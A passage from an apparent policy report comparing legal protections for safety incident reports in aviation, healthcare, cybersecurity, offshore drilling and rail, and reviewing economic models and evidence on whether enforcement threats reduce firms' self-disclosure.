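Under the programme, the airline reports to the same FAA office that inspects it rather than to a third party. If the FAA decides that a disclosure does not qualify, it can bring a case only with evidence from another source, but the airline has to trust the FAA inspectors who oversee it to respect that limit.

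Since 1997, the Aviation Safety Action Program has taken reports from airline employees. A committee reviews the reports and decides which to accept. It has one representative each from the FAA, the airline and the employees' union. When the report is the only evidence of an event, neither the FAA nor the employer punishes the employee. If there is other evidence, protection from the FAA depends on the written agreement among the three parties, and protection from the employer is limited.

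Mills counted about 45,000 reports to this programme in 2009, close to the 48,000 that NASA received. So pilots will report to a body that includes their regulator, at least when it also includes their union and the union must agree to the terms. The separation that pilots demanded in 1975 may have mattered most while they had no say in how the FAA used their reports. Some airline staff told Mills that they now saw NASA's system as mainly a service for private flying.

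Companies disclosed only about 1,200 violations in 2009. There are far fewer airlines than employees, and one disclosure can cover a problem across a whole fleet, so the lower number does not show that companies are less candid than employees.

### Keeping the reports from the public

NASA can publish its reports because it has removed the names. The FAA needs the names for its own programmes, so it relies on an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which otherwise lets anyone request federal records. Part 193 of the aviation regulations allows the FAA to withhold safety information that people gave it voluntarily. By 2010 Part 193 covered both the company and employee programmes.

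On 28 October 2026 the FAA extended this protection to the US Aviation Safety Team, through which the agency and industry groups look for risks across airlines, helicopters, drones and private flying. The order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information on whether members have made recommended improvements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The protection can last indefinitely. It excludes possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish de-identified or combined data.

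The FAA reasoned that participants might hold back sensitive information if the public could later obtain it. The order limits publicity, but the FAA still sees the material. This disadvantages outsiders such as passenger groups, which generally could not use these records to find out whether an airline had made a recommended repair.

### Accident investigation and the European alternative

NASA's system excludes accidents because the NTSB investigates them. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and can demand evidence, so it depends less on voluntary cooperation. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to adopt them or penalise anyone for an accident.

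Federal law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident. Without that rule, one side could use every finding about the cause against the other in court, and airlines and manufacturers would have more reason to fight the investigation. But anyone can read the report, and a family suing an airline can prove the same facts through its own experts. The board's regulations also let litigants use its investigators' factual reports, which are separate from the board's conclusions about the cause.

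The European Union relies more on mandatory reporting than the United States does. Its Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed kinds of safety event, and also provides for voluntary reports. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* contrasts this law with the American arrangement, in which NASA's voluntary system serves some of the same purposes.

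Each EU member state chooses whether its aviation regulator, its accident investigator or another independent body collects reports. That body must handle the reports independently and guard against their use for purposes other than safety. Subject to their criminal law, states must also not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report. A European regulator can therefore collect reports itself if it keeps them apart from its other work. Reporters then have to trust the regulator to maintain that separation, whereas an American pilot can rely on NASA not having her name.

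### From pilots to firms

Much of NASA's system depends on reports coming from individuals. A pilot's account of a misread instruction is still useful after an analyst removes her name, airline and flight number. A company's account of its own maintenance system would lose much of its value without the company's name, because the regulator needs to know which company must make the repair.

The waiver also gives people the most reason to report when someone else saw the mistake. A controller, a co-pilot or another crew may have seen the captain climb too high, so it makes sense for the captain to spend a few minutes on a form that protects against a penalty. A company that finds a fault in its own records may reasonably expect nobody else to find it, so the promise of a waiver gives it much less reason to report.

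The conditions also suit individuals better than companies. Most pilots can go five years without a recorded violation, but a large airline with thousands of daily flights might never qualify. A slip in the cockpit is easy to classify as inadvertent, but an overdue inspection is harder to classify when a manager knew the department was short of staff. Pilots also fly in the aircraft they endanger, so they have a reason other than avoiding penalties to report hazards.

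Unlike the NASA system, the FAA's programme for airlines identifies the firm, reduces the penalty instead of waiving all action, and requires a repair that inspectors can check. The NASA model is easier to apply to a firm's employees than to the firm itself. NASA already runs a similar service with the Federal Railroad Administration for railway workers. But employees can report only what they see, and they cannot commit their employer to fixing it.

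## How can the law keep a safety report out of an enforcement case?

NASA protects a pilot who reports a safety problem by sending back the only record of her name. An agency that needs to know which firm is reporting cannot do that, so the firm depends on rules about who else may see its report and what they may do with it. Lawmakers have written such rules in several industries, usually for a single purpose. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine dangerous industries and concluded that few reporting systems are meant both for learning from incidents and for holding firms to account, because the two goals often require opposite designs.

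A hypothetical American hospital shows how the rules differ. Criminals break into its computers and lock the system that nurses use to check drug doses, and the hospital pays a ransom to get it back. While the system is down, a nurse working from a paper chart gives a patient ten times the correct dose. The patient recovers. Months earlier, an engineer had warned in an email that the hospital's software was out of date. The hospital now has a cyberattack and a medical error to report, and a different law covers each.

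### A use restriction: the cyber incident act

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the hospital would have to report the attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and the ransom within 24 hours of paying it. The reports would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency that helps organisations defend their computers. CISA must review each report immediately. If the attack is part of a continuing threat, CISA sends other organisations a warning that does not identify the victim.

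CISA may share the report with any federal agency, but the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* limits how agencies may use it. They may use it, for example, to find weaknesses in software or to prevent a specific threat of death or serious economic harm. They may also use it to prosecute crimes arising from the incident, which lets the FBI pursue the attackers. Nobody can obtain the report through federal or state freedom of information laws.

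The Act also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating the hospital, or bringing an enforcement action against it, using information they obtained "solely" through the report to CISA. A separate provision keeps the report out of evidence and out of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. That provision also covers drafts and other papers that staff wrote only to prepare the report. Nobody can sue the hospital merely for reporting, but a patient can still sue over the attack.

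The ban on regulatory use has two exceptions. Regulators may use the reports when they write cybersecurity rules. A regulator may also use a report for enforcement if that regulator expressly lets firms meet its own reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. In its 2024 proposed rule, CISA cites the Transportation Security Administration, which already tells the companies it regulates to report cyber incidents to CISA. The ban also does not cover reports that another agency collects under its own rules, even if the firm has given CISA the same information.

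These limits may become more important as the government tries to reduce duplicate reporting. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Two ways of reducing duplication save firms paperwork but remove some of their protection. A regulator can accept the CISA report as its own, but it may then use the report to punish the firm. The government can also excuse a firm from reporting to CISA if the firm has already reported to an agency that shares information with CISA. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes exceptions of this kind. The ban does not apply in that case because the agency with power over the firm received the report directly.

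Firms that stay silent can lose the protection. If CISA suspects that a firm has hidden an incident, it may ask for information, and a firm that answers gets the same protection as one that reported on time. If CISA gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it may issue a subpoena. The U.S. Code then allows CISA to pass the firm's response to the subpoena to prosecutors or federal regulators, who may use it against the firm. This gives firms a good reason to answer CISA's questions, but a weaker one to report before CISA asks. A hospital that expected nobody to notice the attack could wait for CISA to ask, answer promptly and keep the protection. CISA has proposed referring some firms that break the reporting rules for possible exclusion from government contracts, which would make waiting riskier for firms that do business with the government.

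The reporting requirement is not yet in force. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for its final rule and then a May 2026 target. It missed another target in September. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final terms are unknown, so CISA's published interpretation of the protections could still change.

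### A privilege: the patient safety act

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes the hospital's analysis of the overdose privileged, which means it can be withheld from a court or an investigator who could otherwise demand it. Congress passed the Act five years after the Institute of Medicine recommended legal protection for voluntary reports.

A patient safety organisation collects the reports and studies errors for hospitals under contract. It cannot be a health insurer and must have contracts with more than one healthcare provider. Hospitals choose whether to work with a patient safety organisation.

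Under the U.S. Code, the privilege covers analyses and reports that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it, as well as the hospital's deliberations within its system for such reporting. Courts, regulators and licensing boards generally cannot demand this material or admit it as evidence. The material is also confidential, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each disclosure. The Department of Health and Human Services says its civil rights office imposes the fines. The Act also prohibits the hospital from punishing the nurse for reporting in good faith.

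The cyber act bars a regulator from using the report, even if the regulator has it on file, whereas under the patient safety act the regulator normally never receives it.

The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, the bill or any other original record. Nor does it cover information that the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system, even if the hospital sends a copy to the patient safety organisation. The patient's lawyer can therefore get the chart showing the dose, but not the hospital's analysis of why the nurse gave it. In a criminal case, privileged material can be disclosed, but only after a judge examines it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

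### A statistical agency: SafeOCS

SafeOCS collects reports of near misses from offshore oil and gas operations. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement regulates safety on the rigs, but in 2013 it agreed that the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, in a different government department, would run the reporting system. The statistics bureau could make a legal promise that the regulator could not.

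That promise rests on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002, which Congress wrote mainly with government surveys in mind. A statistical agency that collects information under a pledge of confidentiality may use it only for statistical purposes, unless the person or firm that supplied it consents to another use. Regulation and law enforcement against a particular firm are not statistical purposes. An official who wilfully discloses an identifiable report can go to prison for up to five years, a much heavier penalty than the patient safety act's fine.

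The offshore regulator sees trends and lessons with the identities removed, so it cannot use them to tell which company to inspect, just as the FAA cannot with NASA's reports. Companies must still report serious injuries, fires and other listed incidents directly to the regulator, and SafeOCS does not protect those reports.

### A third-party collector with a waiver: rail close calls

The Federal Railroad Administration began the Confidential Close Call Reporting System as a pilot project in 2007. Railway workers now send reports to NASA, which removes the identifying details. A team from the railway company, the unions and the regulator then studies the reports and recommends fixes.

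The workers' protection comes from a written agreement among the same three parties. The company promises not to discipline a worker for an event she reports on the agreed terms, and the regulator promises not to penalise her. The regulator also has to waive some of its rules, which would otherwise require the company to suspend the certificate of a driver who passed a stop signal. The agreements generally exclude deliberate misconduct, events involving alcohol or drugs, and accidents that the company must report by law.

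A 2012 midterm evaluation for the regulator found that derailments had decreased at one pilot site. But the company and unions there had volunteered and were already willing to work together, so the same system might work less well on a railway where managers and workers distrusted each other.

### Sharing by consent: the British cyber agreement

If the hospital were in England, it might call the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations under cyberattack. It might reasonably worry that whatever it told the NCSC would reach the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and can fine organisations that fail to secure personal data.

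In a September 2023 memorandum of understanding between the two bodies, the NCSC agreed to seek an organisation's consent before giving the ICO any information the organisation had shared in confidence. The ICO agreed to look at how it could give organisations credit for working with the NCSC, including when it sets penalties.

The memorandum does not excuse the hospital from reporting to the ICO. Data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the ICO about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, so the ICO will often know about the attack anyway. The memorandum mainly protects what the hospital tells the NCSC while the two are trying to stop the attack.

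### Finding the same facts another way

Suppose a federal regulator reads the American hospital's report to CISA and then demands the engineer's email about the outdated software. The email is older than the report, so the ban on using the report as evidence does not cover it. The hospital could argue that the demand was a forbidden use of the report. But once the regulator has the email, its case no longer depends "solely" on what the hospital told CISA.

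CISA's interpretation leaves investigators considerable room. CISA says in its proposed rule that nobody could attach a report to an application for a search warrant, but that the information in the report could support the application. If a firm commissions a forensic report, in which experts reconstruct an attack, to investigate an incident, CISA also considers that report open to discovery, even if the firm later uses it to fill in CISA's form.

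Under *Kastigar*, prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from an independent source, but the cyber act does not require this of regulators, so the hospital might have to work out for itself how the regulator knew what to ask for. The FAA's rule on NASA reports is stricter because it also covers information derived from them. An earlier law on critical infrastructure information, passed in 2002, explicitly preserves the right of governments and private parties to get the same information by other means and use it in any lawful way, according to the U.S. Code.

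The patient safety act also allows anyone to analyse the same event independently. A state inspector investigating an overdose can read the chart and interview the nurse. But the patient safety organisation must keep the hospital's report confidential, so the inspector normally has to learn about the overdose from a complaint, a routine visit or a report that state law requires. SafeOCS gives similar protection, at least while the industry has enough companies that the published lessons do not reveal which one reported.

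The railway waiver, like the FAA's, generally protects a driver who reported a missed stop signal even if a manager hears about it from someone else.

### State prosecutors, private plaintiffs and foreign regulators

The cyber act bars the use of reports as evidence in every federal and state court, so neither prosecutors nor a patient's lawyer can introduce the hospital's report. Federal prosecutors may still use it to investigate crimes that arise out of the incident, and the Act does not limit this to crimes by the attackers. If an executive knowingly paid a ransom to a group under American sanctions, investigators might use what the hospital had told CISA.

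Courts have applied the patient safety privilege against private plaintiffs, even in cases that had little to do with medical care. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital’s Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023) describes how Kimberly Beylotte fell while visiting a hospital and sought its report on the accident. A Florida appeals court ruled that the privilege covered the report even though she was not a patient. This may encourage hospitals to write candid reports, but it makes it harder for an injured person to find out what happened.

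The agreements cover fewer people. The railway agreement binds the company, the unions and the regulator, but not a passenger who sues after an accident. The British memorandum covers only the NCSC and the ICO, and does not legally bind either of them.

None of the five arrangements can bind a foreign regulator. If the hospital's owner also ran clinics in France and the attack exposed patients' records there, French authorities could demand a separate account of the attack. The owner's lawyers would then have to prepare the American report assuming that a regulator elsewhere might ask for the same facts. American law could keep CISA's copy confidential but could not stop the French authorities from penalising the company for what they found.

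### Narrow rulings and expired laws

Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records about "any adverse medical incident", which conflicts with the federal privilege. In a case brought by the Charles family, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover records that state law required hospitals to create and keep. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review that ruling, arguing that it let state law override Congress's definition of protected material. If other courts followed the Florida ruling, a state could shrink the privilege by requiring hospitals to keep more records.

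In *Tallahassee Memorial v Wiles*, before Florida's First District Court of Appeal, another hospital relied on the federal privilege to withhold a report that the state constitution would have let the patient see. The law firm Post & Schell says the court ruled that federal law controls when a hospital cannot obey both federal and state law. One judge dissented, arguing that the privilege covers only documents a hospital created solely to report to a patient safety organisation.

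The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that "sole purpose" test in May 2024 in *In re Baycare Medical Group Inc*. Dr Tara Loux had sued her former employers for discrimination, and the trial judge had ordered them to hand over their quality files and referral logs. He had required the employers to show that they created or kept the documents only to report to a patient safety organisation. The Eleventh Circuit found nothing in the Act to support that requirement and told him to reconsider. After reading the files privately, he ruled that the privilege covered them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024).

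The cyber act does contain the words "sole purpose", so a firm could not use the same argument to protect a forensic report. A hospital can write one candid analysis of a medical error, use it to improve care and still have a good claim to privilege. After a cyber attack, any analysis that a firm also needs for repairs or insurance is open to discovery unless another privilege applies, such as the one for communications with its lawyers. This may lead firms to prepare a short form for CISA and keep their fuller analysis with their lawyers, where it is less useful to other organisations facing the same attackers.

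Uncertainty can weaken a privilege even where hospitals often win. Faben (2024), a lawyer who defends hospitals, writes that Pennsylvania courts have applied the patient safety act unevenly. He repeats a warning that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". His clients benefit from a broad privilege, but the problem he describes is real, because hospital staff must decide how candid to be long before a court decides who may read what they wrote.

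Protections can also expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats, lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Companies then could not be sure what would protect any new information they shared. Congress revived the act that November, but only for a few months.

Some of the five arrangements would survive political change better than others. Unlike Garfield's promise to the meatpackers, the protections in the cyber, patient safety and statistical acts are statutory. A president cannot lawfully cancel them by order, though Congress can change them. The parties to the railway and British agreements could withdraw more easily. De-identification gives more lasting protection, because a later government cannot recover names that NASA no longer holds.

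| Arrangement | Who receives the report | Who may see it | What it may not be used for | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident act, 2022 (reporting requirement not yet in force) | CISA | Federal agencies, for listed purposes; others see anonymised warnings | Regulating or penalising the firm; evidence in court | Regulators that accept CISA reports as their own; facts from other sources; subpoenaed answers |
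| Patient safety act, 2005 | A patient safety organisation | The provider and the organisation, with limited further sharing | Lawsuits, regulatory cases and professional discipline | Original and separate records; some criminal cases |
| SafeOCS | Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Authorised statistical staff; the regulator sees results without identities | Anything other than statistics, unless the reporter consents | Incidents that companies must report directly to the regulator |
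| Rail close calls | NASA | A joint team, after NASA removes identifying details | Disciplining or penalising the worker who reported | Accidents, deliberate misconduct, alcohol and drugs; outsiders are not bound |
| NCSC and ICO memorandum, 2023 | NCSC | NCSC; the ICO if the organisation consents | No general ban on use; the limit is on sharing with the ICO | Separate duty to report data breaches to the ICO; not legally binding |

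## Does the threat of enforcement reduce what firms disclose?

Lawmakers who restrict the use of safety reports assume that firms tell less to an agency that can punish them. Economists have shown that the threat of punishment can also have the opposite effect, because a firm that expects inspectors to find its violation may report it first in return for a lower penalty. Researchers have looked for this effect among American factories. Aviation authorities have counted reports before and after changing the protection for people who report.

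### When it pays to confess

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard model of self-reporting. If a firm that knows it has broken a rule reports the violation, it pays a reduced penalty, *r*, and the agency does not inspect it. If it stays silent, the agency inspects it with probability *p*, finds the violation and charges the full penalty, *s*. The basic model assumes the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million like a certain loss of $1 million. Such a firm reports if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, the average penalty for staying silent.

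Suppose a firm that stays silent about a violation has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and paying a $10 million penalty. Silence then costs it $1 million on average, so it reports if the penalty for a reported violation is $0.9 million. But if the report would also help people harmed by the violation to sue, at an expected cost to the firm of $0.4 million, reporting costs $1.3 million and the firm stays silent. It would report if the penalty for reported violations were low enough, if the report were privileged, or if the chance of detection were high enough.

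| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalty of $0.9 million, no lawsuits | $0.9 million | $1 million | Reports |
| The report also exposes the firm to lawsuits | $1.3 million | $1 million | Stays silent |
| The agency cuts the reduced penalty to $0.5 million | $0.9 million | $1 million | Reports |
| A privilege keeps the report out of lawsuits | $0.9 million | $1 million | Reports |
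| The chance of detection rises to 20 per cent | $1.3 million | $2 million | Reports |

The table assumes that only a report leads to lawsuits. If detection also led to lawsuits, staying silent would cost a firm $40,000 more at a 10 per cent chance of detection, too little to change any of the decisions.

A lower penalty costs the treasury money, and a privilege makes it harder for injured people to prove their case. More inspections cost taxpayers money but prevent more violations. Suppose a firm could save $1.2 million by skipping maintenance. Under the lower penalty or the privilege, it could skip the work, report itself, pay $0.9 million and still save $0.3 million. With enough inspections to make the chance of detection 20 per cent, breaking the rule would cost it at least $1.3 million, so it would do the maintenance.

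Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in making enforcement cheaper. If the agency sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, breaking the rule costs a firm as much on average as it did before, so the discount does not encourage violations. The agency also no longer has to inspect firms that confess. If 100 of 1,000 firms break a rule and confess, an agency that inspects a tenth of the rest makes 90 inspections instead of 100. Firms that dislike risk benefit as well, because they pay a known penalty instead of risking a larger one.

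The penalty discount for reporting has to be large when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, a firm will report only if the agency cuts the penalty by at least 90 per cent. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small given firms' chances of being caught.

In this model, enforcement both deters violations and leads firms to disclose them. If nobody could punish a violation, a firm would risk nothing by staying silent, and even a generous discount on the penalty would give it no reason to report. Likewise, NASA's waiver is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. But the agency that collects the reports does not have to be the enforcer, because a firm has a reason to confess as long as some agency can find the violation from other evidence and penalise it.

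### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a firm knows when it has broken the rules, but Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged that a real firm may not, perhaps because it does not realise that a chemical it uses is regulated. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, therefore treated looking for violations and correcting them as separate problems, each needing its own incentive.

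Suppose the firm in the example thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it has broken a rule, and an audit would cost $50,000. Without an audit, its expected cost is a fifth of $1 million, or $200,000. With one, its expected cost is $50,000 plus a fifth of $0.9 million, or $230,000. The firm would report a violation it knew about, but it has no reason to search for one. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that an agency could correct this by making fines depend on how hard a firm had looked for violations. The agency would then have to judge that effort, which may be difficult from outside.

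Near misses are a bigger gap. If a near miss breaks no rule, nobody can penalise the firm for it, so the firm risks nothing by staying silent, however likely detection is. An afternoon of paperwork is then enough to put the firm off reporting, and more inspections or heavier fines for violations will not change that. Lawmakers can make it an offence not to report, as the European Union has for some aviation events, but the threat is weak if only the people involved know that anything happened.

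The model also covers only one decision, whereas a factory and its inspectors may deal with each other for decades. An owner might report a violation at a loss this year to earn the inspectors' trust, or hide one because customers would hear about it. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) models an agency that is more lenient in future towards firms that report their own violations. Firms in that model audit more, and disclose and repair more of their accidental violations. Under reasonable conditions, however, reporting could become a substitute for deliberate compliance. For example, a firm might report a late form and then cut corners on pollution control while inspectors focused on other firms.

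Kaplow and Shavell's paper contains a partial answer. In a version of their model where violations differ in seriousness, the agency inspects firms most often if they report nothing, but it also inspects those that admit only to small violations. Otherwise a firm could avoid inspection for a large violation by admitting to a small one. Only firms that admit to the most serious violations escape inspection.

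In laboratory experiments on honesty, many participants report truthfully even when a lie would earn them money and nobody could catch them. These experiments have an advantage over field studies because the experimenter can control or estimate how many people had something to report. But the participants are often students playing for small sums, and they usually decide alone. In a company, an engineer who wants to be honest may first have to persuade a lawyer and a finance director. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what individuals, such as nurses or pilots, will report than to what companies will.

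### The EPA's offer to companies

Much of the evidence about companies concerns the Audit Policy, a safe harbour that the EPA announced in December 1995. A company that finds its own violation through an audit or a compliance management system, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation another way but meets the other conditions, the EPA cuts that part by 75 per cent. The EPA also does not recommend criminal prosecution, as long as managers did not take part in the violation or conceal it. The agency can still charge the company whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so that competitors that spent money on compliance are not at a disadvantage.

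That last condition makes the offer much less attractive when a violation was profitable. Suppose the full penalty of $10 million consists of $2 million that the company saved and $8 million of punishment. If the EPA waives all the punishment, reporting still costs $2 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of $1 million if the chance of detection is 10 per cent. A company that forgot to file a form has saved almost nothing, so the waiver removes nearly the whole penalty. If companies reason as they do in the model, they should report many violations that saved them little money and few that saved them a lot.

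### Which companies came forward

Short and Toffel (2005), in *Turning Themselves In*, compiled data on the companies that used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if inspectors had visited recently, the authorities had taken enforcement action against them, or an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in*, found a similar pattern in hazardous waste enforcement and disclosure records. Facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to disclose than those with a low chance of inspection.

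Both results fit the model, but they may have causes other than fear of detection. An inspector may explain a rule the company had never heard of. Inspectors also tend to go where they expect to find problems, and a site with more problems has more to disclose. Nobody could count the violations that companies found but did not report, so neither study can show what share of known violations they reported.

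Short and Toffel also compared state laws and found some evidence that companies disclosed more where a state statute gave them immunity, but none that they disclosed more where a statute made their audits privileged. In the worked example, a privilege was enough to restore reporting. Companies may not have trusted the state privilege, since it does not necessarily keep an audit from a federal agency or court. Or they may have worried more about fines than about lawsuits.

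*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy but that regulators had found breaking an environmental law during the same period. The study suggested that agencies could do relatively little to increase disclosure.

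The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Regulators often discover violations by inspecting, so the second group had probably been inspected more than ordinary companies. If inspections also prompt companies to disclose, both groups would have been inspected often and would look alike. The study also counted companies, while Short and Toffel counted facilities, and a visit to one factory may have little influence on a company that owns fifty. Inspections may still have an effect, but this evidence is a reason not to treat it as settled.

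Research on company accounts is consistent with the sceptical study. Pfarrer and colleagues examined more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected earnings they had misreported. Companies were more likely to come forward under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do so in response to formal regulatory sanctions. Correcting past earnings can lower the share price and lead to lawsuits, so these companies were more like the silent firm in the worked example than a factory that had missed a filing date. The study concerns financial reporting rather than safety, but it suggests that enforcement can discourage companies from disclosing problems when disclosing them is expensive.

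### What they confessed to

The EPA cited the policy's track record as evidence of its success. According to Stafford, the policy's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey in 1999 of a small number of companies that had used it. Most respondents were satisfied, but this was likely given that they had received lower fines and had chosen to respond.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed with those EPA staff detected. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. In the 2002 version of the study, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues noted that disclosed cases were more likely to concern reporting than emissions. The comparison of 551 companies found the same tendency.

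The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, which accounts for some of this. The EPA can also claim the money a company saved through a violation, which probably accounts for more. Ease of detection may matter too, because officials can notice a missing form by checking their own files but may have to be at the pipe at the right time to see an illegal discharge. Companies may have disclosed mainly what the EPA was most likely to discover anyway. If so, the policy saved the agency some work but gave it little information about serious dangers.

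Disclosures of minor violations could still be useful if they come from companies that are fixing problems at their plants, and regulators seem to have believed that they do. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that these facilities went on to improve their compliance. In the 2008 version of the paper, facilities that had committed to police themselves also had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

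The averages hid a large difference between facilities. The 2008 version contained strong evidence of these effects at those with clean records but none at those with a history of problems. Regulators could therefore learn something from disclosures by facilities they already had reason to trust, but much less from disclosures by the others. In Stafford's data on hazardous waste, facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later, and the reduction was larger for those with poor records. This may be because well-run facilities were rarely inspected anyway. The pattern is still worrying because, if it is common, inspectors were cutting inspections most at the kind of facility where Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement.

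It is also unclear whether disclosing caused any of the improvement. A new manager who decides to clean up a factory may disclose its old violations as a first step, and the factory would have become cleaner even without the Audit Policy. An agency deciding where to send inspectors can treat disclosure as a sign of improvement whether or not it was the cause. But it cannot assume that rewarding more companies for disclosing would make more factories cleaner.

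Short's research on hundreds of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act suggests that inspectors should not leave long gaps between visits. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that companies that committed to policing themselves complied better under certain conditions, and that monitoring them worked better than warning them.

### Near collisions, 1968 to 1972

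Before the FAA or NASA ran the reporting programmes of the 1970s, the FAA tried offering immunity for one kind of event. On 1 January 1968 it began a planned one-year study of near collisions in the air. Under the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), pilots, controllers and anyone else involved in a reported near collision would face no enforcement or other adverse action from the agency. In December 1969, *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) confirmed that the offer would stay open until the end of 1971. The FAA then withdrew it.

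*Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 near misses a year while the immunity lasted and 231 in 1972, a fall of 86 per cent. Air traffic did not fall nearly that much, so most of the drop must have come from near misses that were no longer reported to the FAA. The official count therefore greatly overstated any improvement in safety.

The immunity's initial effect on reporting is harder to establish. The FAA had encouraged pilots to report near collisions since 1959. An earlier voluntary programme, run by the Civil Aeronautics Board, had allowed officials to discipline a pilot using information from other sources. When the FAA introduced the immunity in 1968, it also announced a special study and invited everyone to contribute. The attention this drew would probably have produced more reports even without the immunity.

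The drop in 1972 is better evidence, because the withdrawal of immunity was an obvious change that year, though other causes may have mattered too. Some pilots and controllers may have stopped helping because they distrusted the FAA's handling of the data, and others because they assumed the agency had finished its study and no longer needed them. A single drop at one agency cannot separate these explanations, but it was so large that it is hard to believe losing immunity had no effect.

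The FAA's counts were also unreliable in later years. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the totals for 1983 and 1984 were incomplete because regional offices had not sent full reports to Washington. If two aircraft passed within 500 feet and neither crew filed a report, the agency classified the event as an "operational error" rather than a near collision. The agency introduced a new monitoring system in 1985. Pilots reported 758 near collisions that year, compared with 568 in 1980 and 102 in 2011, according to the federal table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*. These numbers depend on what pilots chose to report and how officials recorded it, so the decline after 1985 does not by itself show how much safer flying became.

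### Denmark and the Netherlands

Advocates of non-punitive reporting often cite Denmark, but incident reports there first declined because of publicity. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Christensen (2007), in a presentation for the authority, recalled that airlines and other operators complained and that accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

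The Danish parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to make safety reporting compulsory for aviation staff such as pilots and controllers. In return, the authorities could not prosecute people on the basis of their reports or disclose those reports. Breaching this confidentiality is an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The law took effect in August, and two years later Denmark told ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, that reporting had clearly improved.

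Denmark's parliament introduced the duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The duty alone might have produced some increase. The officials who described the improvement were responsible for the system and had no similar country without the law to compare it with. Denmark's experience still shows that a regulator can receive more reports when it collects them itself, at least if the law limits what it can do with them. It is weaker evidence that fear of punishment had been the main obstacle to reporting.

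A Dutch case concerns punishment more directly. In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam when they saw a tug pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway. Prosecutors criminally charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that the number of incident reports from controllers then fell by half. The head of the Dutch air traffic control service said it was "still suffering because of" the case.

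He ran the organisation that employed the controllers, and the figure came up at a workshop that favoured the Danish approach, so it is less reliable than an independent count. But the account is plausible, and it shows a risk that an aviation regulator cannot remove by policy. A regulator can promise not to penalise a controller, but only the law or prosecutors can stop a criminal case. The controllers also became more careful about what they wrote without seeing anyone go to prison.

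### Violations that inspectors can find, and events that only the crew saw

Studies of factories suggest, though not unanimously, that the threat of enforcement can increase reporting, whereas the aviation cases suggest that it discourages reporting. Both results can be right if the chance of detection differs enough between the two settings.

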